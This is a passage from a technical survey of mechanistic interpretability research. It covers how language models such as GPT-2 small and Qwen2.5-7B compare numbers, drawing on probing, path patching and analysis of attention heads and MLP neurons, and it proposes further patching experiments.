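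They also trained the models on this task with an added term that rewarded an accurate probe. Average accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 91.6% under ordinary training, although it fell slightly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Better representations may improve accuracy, but this training changed the model as well as the probe, so the result does not show that the original models used the information the probe decoded.

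Zhu and colleagues found that their models stored values they largely did not use. A probe could read the input numbers at every later position in the prompt, yet replacing the activations at words and punctuation had almost no effect on the answer. Even at the digits, the model did not use everything a probe could read. In the problem 5678 + 1234, the researchers replaced the activation at the 6 with the one at the second digit of 9999, which encodes the value so far, 99. The answer changed only from 6912 to 7212, as if the first number had become 5978, so the addition used the new digit and not the two-digit value.

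The effect of pushing activations along a magnitude direction also depends on the layer. During comparisons in Llama, Cacioli found that the effect was about four times that of a random direction in layer 5, but only 1.2 times in layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest. Cacioli's probes could not have shown which layer to choose, because each had 4,096 weights to fit 26 numbers and so R² was 1.0 in every layer.

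Early and late layers also differ when models count. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six open models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters on lists too long for them to count exactly. In an early layer of five of the models, a linear readout still rose with the true count, at 30% to 50% of its rate on shorter lists. In the last layer, it fell as the count rose. A model can also mishandle a number that is easy to read from its activations. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), extra training made the last digit of a sum highly readable in a small model's activations, but the model still did not reliably extend addition to longer numbers.

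For attention, a more direct test would shift one number's activation along the probe's direction and measure whether that number's attention score changes. A head's query-key matrix has low rank and may discard that direction, and even a head that attends to numbers may do so because of features other than their size. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 11 of the 20 heads most important for addition attend to the two numbers and copy their helices to the final token. The MLPs at that token do most of the combining.

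## Where pretrained models carry out number comparison

Researchers have traced most steps of a number comparison in two pretrained models, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In both, attention heads move the numbers to MLPs, which compare them. GPT-J adds two numbers in a similar way, with heads bringing them together and MLPs combining them. In the Max-of-K models, a head instead does the comparison itself by giving the larger number a higher attention score.

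### Start years and end years in GPT-2

GPT-2 small usually continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested it on 10,000 sentences of this form in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They used only years that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, as it splits 1732 into 17 and 32, so that a single token completes the end year. On average, the model assigned valid end years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

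To find the parts responsible, they used path patching, a kind of activation patching that changes what one part of the model sends to another while leaving its other connections unchanged. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with a start year ending in 01. A part that normally raises the probability of years above 32 will then raise the probability of all years above 01, which makes the model's predictions worse.

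The largest effects came from the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0), the last four layers. These MLPs depend on seven of the model's 144 heads, all in layers 5 to 9. When only the connections in this circuit carried the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the probability difference was still 72.7 points. In the reverse experiment, it fell to −36.6, so the model assigned more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

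The heads attend from the last token to the two-digit start year. Hanna and colleagues multiplied each head's output by the matrix that turns the model's final residual stream into output scores, and found that the start year's own score rose most. After reading 1732, for example, a head mainly raises the score for 32, not for later years such as 33 or 60, which means it passes the start year to the last token without comparing it with anything.

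The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of years after the start year, and the MLP in layer 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 of those years. The MLP in layer 8 affects the output mostly through these later MLPs. Patching its effect on them lowered performance by 39%, while patching its direct effect on the output lowered it by 14%.

Each neuron adds a fixed pattern of output scores, and its activation only scales that pattern. This comparison requires a pattern that changes with the start year, so no single neuron can do it. In layer 10, the ten most important of the MLP's 3,072 neurons together roughly produce this pattern, and adding more neurons makes the cut-off sharper.

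The circuit also handles sentences about price ranges, but it is not a general understanding of order. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts years after 32. Hanna and colleagues note that the MLPs might have memorised which years follow which. When they removed all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only to 64.7 points, so a magnitude direction cannot be the whole explanation.

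This task can't show whether a head would compare two numbers in its attention scores, because the end year isn't in the text yet and so has no key. The model instead has to compare 32 with a hundred possible outputs. The heads could still have ranked start years by size, but they don't seem to do so. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding by saying that the heads attend consistently to the start year, regardless of its value.

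### What the query-key matrices of these heads select

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) examined three of the seven heads. They applied singular-value decomposition to each head's query-key matrix, including its biases, to split the score into a sum of contributions from separate pieces. They then trained a mask to keep only the pieces GPT-2 needs to reproduce its own predictions on the year task.

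In the Max-of-K models, one such piece ranks all the numbers. In GPT-2, the pieces pick out the token that holds the start year. One piece in head 1 of layer 9 gave this token its highest score in every prompt and contributed 7.1 on average, and another gave it the highest score in 99.8% of prompts. In head 9 of layer 6, a single piece picked out the start year in every prompt and added 10.7 on average. Head 5 of layer 5 has a piece that adds 19.1.

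Ahmad and colleagues describe the piece in layer 6 as discriminating between numbers, but a piece can find numbers without judging their size. If it ranked start years, its contribution would rise from 1702 to 1798. The paper gives only averages and standard deviations, such as 10.7 and 2.9. Some of that spread could come from the size of the year, and plotting the contribution against the year would show how much.

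A piece that gives the start year the highest score doesn't necessarily matter, either. Another piece in the layer 9 head did so in 91% of prompts, yet the trained mask removed it almost entirely. The remaining pieces, about 5% of the total across heads and MLPs, reproduced the full model's exact prediction only 33% of the time. Exact match is a strict measure when many end years are valid, but the result suggests that the discarded pieces still had some effect.

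A whole head can also show the expected attention pattern without causing the answer, as the title of *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) indicates. The paper uses attention to the start year to screen for candidate heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, three open models that solve the year task almost perfectly.

A head can also be essential to the answer without making the comparison. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small relies mainly on two attention heads for the task, while Pythia-160M uses five heads and a group of MLP components in layers 10 and 11. Those MLP components also help with subject-verb agreement, so they are not specific to numbers. The GPT-2 result seems to conflict with the account by Hanna and colleagues, who give the model's MLPs the main role, but both could be right, because removing a head that delivers the start year would ruin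 the answer even if an MLP did all the comparing.

Heads can also favour larger numbers through their outputs. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes heads that move a token to the next item in a sequence, such as from Monday to Tuesday. The paper also reports that the model's weights show a bias towards numbers larger than those in the prompt. A bias of this kind would come from a head's output-value circuit, and the head's attention scores could be the same for every number.

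### Two numbers in Qwen

A prompt such as "The maximum of 60 and 20 is" contains both numbers, so an attention head could compare them in its scores. Hindupur and colleagues studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handles such prompts, each preceded by one worked example. The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. Most of the experiments used pairs whose numbers differ by at least 10, and so have different first digits. Qwen reads numbers digit by digit, so the first digit of its answer shows which number it chose.

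Patching experiments showed that Qwen works out which position holds the maximum before it retrieves the number. In one case, the researchers gave the model a prompt with 12 and 61 and inserted activations from a prompt with 99 and 61. If the patch had carried over the number 99 as the answer, the model would have written 99, but it wrote 12. The patch had made the model treat the first number as the larger one, and the model then took the digits from its own prompt.

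The comparison starts at the last digit of the first number. In layer 13, a direction u in the residual stream tracks that number's size. Replacing only the component along u switched the answer to the intended number in 94% of test cases. The representations of the numbers also lie on a curve in this layer, as in the models described in the previous section, but the model can make this comparison using u alone.

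Hindupur and colleagues trained the direction u to have this effect, which makes the 94% less surprising, although they tested it on new examples. Replacing the entire vector at the same position worked in only 7% of cases. They acknowledge that the training method can find shortcuts the model doesn't normally use. The later steps are more convincing because they involve particular heads and neurons.

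Head 14 in layer 14 attends from the last digit of the second number back to the first number, whatever the first number's value. It copies information about the first number's size to the second number's position. Its average attention does not rise with the first number's value, as it would if the head scored the first number higher when it was larger than the second.

There the model adds the two sizes in the same residual stream:

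x = f₁(y₁) v₁ + f₂(y₂) v₂.

Here y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that increase with them, though not necessarily linearly. The directions v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.08. If v₁ equaled v₂ and f₁ equaled f₂, 60 and 20 would give the same sum as 20 and 60, so the model couldn't use it to determine which number was larger. In layer 13, the direction for the first number was closer to v₂, so the head separates the two directions as it copies.

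With unit vectors, projecting x onto v₁ − v₂ gives

x · (v₁ − v₂) = 1.08 (f₁(y₁) − f₂(y₂)).

If the two functions are similar, the sign of this result shows which number is larger. A later part of the model can therefore compare the numbers without attending to the text again.

The table shows how often patching at the second number's position made the model choose the intended number. In each test, the two prompts differed in either the first number or the second.

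| What the patch replaced | First number differed | Second number differed |
|---|---|---|
| Component along v₁ | 71% | not tested |
| Component along v₂ | 0% | 79% |
| Both components, as a plane | 81% | 95% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

Patching the plane, which spans only two of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions, worked almost as well as patching the whole stream when only the first digit of the answer was counted. When the second number differed and the researchers checked the whole answer, patching the plane still succeeded in 94% of cases, but the full patch succeeded in 11.5%. The full patch also copied digits from the other prompt, producing mixtures such as 59, which combines the 5 of 52 with the 9 of 89.

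### Twelve neurons that compare the numbers

MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 read this plane. Hindupur and colleagues estimated the effect of all 37,888 neurons in these two MLPs and found 12, six in each layer, that ranked in the top 20 whether the first or the second number changed. When they held these 12 at their original values, patching the plane became much less effective.

Some of the six neurons in layer 14 respond when the numbers fall in a particular range, and others compare the two numbers but only within a limited range. The neurons in layer 15 combine these signals into a comparison that works over the whole range. Their activation is positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is. They write the result along a single direction. Replacing only the component along that direction changed the choice in every test case where the first number differed and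 in 65.5% of those where the second did.

It isn't clear why the model needs the local stage, since a linear projection of the plane would be enough to compare the numbers. The experiments show only that these parts can control the answer. Qwen might be able to compare the numbers another way if these parts were missing. The researchers also chose numbers with different first digits, which left out pairs such as 61 and 64 that the model also compares correctly.

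### Three numbers

Given three numbers, Qwen seems to keep track of the largest so far. At the second number, it compares the first two and records whether the second is larger. At the third number, heads 14 and 18 in layer 14 bring in the sizes of the first and second numbers, and MLP neurons compute whether the third is the largest.

For 20, 60 and 40, the model would mark 60 as the largest so far but would not mark 40. The last marked number is always the maximum, because the model would also have marked any larger number after it. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that the model checks the marks from last to first, so it would find the largest number by finding the last marked one. They have not tested this idea.

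At the end of the prompt, head 27 in layer 20 attends mainly to the position of the maximum. Its attention pattern looks like that of a Max-of-K head, which ranks the numbers directly. But MLPs have already compared the numbers by layer 15, so the head may only detect the result of that comparison. Hindupur and colleagues do not settle how the head works, and it could also use the numbers' sizes.

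The evidence for three numbers is weaker than for two. When the first or second number differed between prompts, patches at the third number almost never changed the model's answer, so the researchers measured how far the output scores moved instead.

An earlier paper, *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023), also found attention that depends on the size of the numbers. In its task, a model picks the number with a given rank from a list, such as the second in order. In one test, the two numbers that mattered were always at positions 8 and 12. On average, the lower layers attended to both numbers and the upper layers attended to the answer. When the positions varied, average attention was even across the list, so the heads were probably not just favouring positions 8 and 12. But these averages cover 60% of the heads, so they cannot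 show whether any single head ranks numbers or finds those that an earlier layer has marked.

### Yes-or-no comparisons across model families

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and compared the output scores for "Yes" and "No". All six were at least 98% accurate. The researchers then swapped the two numbers to reverse the correct answer, and replaced each head's output at the last position with its output from the other version of the question.

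The table shows how much of the difference between the two versions the most effective heads restored. The last column shows whether the "yes" and "no" prompts formed separate groups in the residual stream before the top head's layer.

| Model | Top head | Next head | Separate before the top head's layer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32% | 28% | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37% | 20% | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 17% | No |
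| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 13% | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 9% | Yes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 7% | Yes |

In the Qwen models, the top heads' outputs clearly separated "yes" from "no", although the input to their layer did not. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, heads 5 and 7 in layer 24 both showed this separation, and so did the input to layer 25. Adding to a head's output the direction that separates the two answers steadily shifted the model's preference and often reversed its answer. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these heads help create the comparison signal rather than merely amplify an existing one.

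In Llama 3 8B, the two groups were already separate at layer 13, two layers before the top head. In Gemma 2 9B, they began to separate around layer 18, before the top head in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues therefore describe the computation in these models as distributed over many parts. The patching results support this better for Gemma, whose top head barely stood out, than for Llama, whose top head had a slightly larger effect than the one in Qwen2.5-7B and a wider lead over the next head.

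The separation in Qwen shows that the heads bring a useful signal to the last position, but it doesn't show that their scores compare the numbers. Bhardia and colleagues looked for the separation only at the last position. An MLP could have already finished the comparison at the second number, and the head could have just copied the result from there. This would fit the findings of Hindupur and colleagues, who located the result at the second number in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The top head in the related Qwen2.5-7B is later, in layer 18. The two studies used different prompts, so this link remains a hypothesis.

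The result of the comparison could already have been present at the last position. Bhardia and colleagues plotted only the two directions in which the activations vary most, so they could have missed a smaller difference between "yes" and "no" along another direction. A trained classifier would be a more sensitive check. Yuchi and colleagues used such classifiers to read the larger number from higher layers with over 95% accuracy.

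Most of these questions also don't require the model to compare whole numbers, because two random four-digit numbers have different first digits about 89% of the time, and comparing those digits is then enough to answer. Patching the position of either number's first digit changed the output in all six models.

### Patching scores apart from values

A head's output depends on both its attention weights and its values, so replacing the whole output can't show whether its scores matter. Replacing the two separately is more informative. Suppose a model is given "The maximum of 60 and 20 is", and the replacement activations come from "The maximum of 10 and 20 is". If only the queries and keys are replaced, the head attends as it would for 10 and 20 but still uses the value vectors for 60 and 20. If only the values are replaced, it attends as it did for 60 and 20 but uses the value vectors for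 10 and 20.

The table shows the expected answers if one head determines the outcome. Without any patch, the answer is 60.

| What the head does | With the other prompt's queries and keys | With the other prompt's values |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the numbers and copies the largest | 20 | 10 |
| Finds the number that an earlier layer marked as largest and copies it | 20 | 10 |
| Copies the first number for an MLP to compare | 60 | 20 |
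| Moves a finished result from another position | 60 | 20 |

If replacing the queries and keys leaves the answer unchanged, the head is not comparing the numbers in its scores. If the answer does change, the head might be ranking the numbers itself or looking for an earlier result. To tell these apart, one could change only part of the key. Moving the residual-stream vector of the 60 by an amount δ along a magnitude direction w, for the key only, changes its score by

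δ · xᵢᵀ M w,

where xᵢ is the vector at the query's position and M is the query-key matrix. If the head ranks numbers by size, this should redirect its attention. If it looks for a mark, attention should move only when the mark changes. In Qwen, head 27 of layer 20 would be the obvious place to try this.

In GPT-2's year circuit, the heads attend to the start year, and their output promotes that same year. If the heads only pass the number on, replacing their value vectors with those for another year should change the predictions far more than replacing their queries and keys.

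The published experiments on Qwen do not separately patch where a head attends and what it reads. Hindupur and colleagues patched head outputs, and their evidence that head 14 only copies is that its attention stays steady. Bhardia and colleagues traced connections between heads, such as one from layer 20 to the two top heads in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, but they give a single figure for each connection, which does not show whether the earlier head affects where the later ones attend or what they read.

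The experiment is practical in models of this size. Guo and colleagues, for example, patched keys alone in their study of outdated values in Qwen2.5-7B. Haklay and colleagues swapped two heads' query-key weight matrices separately from their output-value circuits. They combined the two effects into one measure of how similar the heads are, but did not report this measure for the year task.

Another way to look for a comparison is to compute a table of query-key scores for number tokens directly from a pretrained model's weights. No published study appears to have done this. The analysis by Ahmad and colleagues comes closest, but it shows which token in a sentence the heads select, not how their scores change from one number to another.

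For Qwen, a table of single digits would need only 100 entries, but it would describe first-layer heads best, and the known comparison happens much later. For later layers, one could average each two-digit number's residual-stream vectors at its last digit and use the averages in place of token embeddings. With the second number as the query and the first as the key, this gives a 90-by-90 table. Head 14 in layer 14 should have nearly the same score throughout. A head that tests whether the first number is larger would have high scores on one side of the diagonal and low scores on the other.
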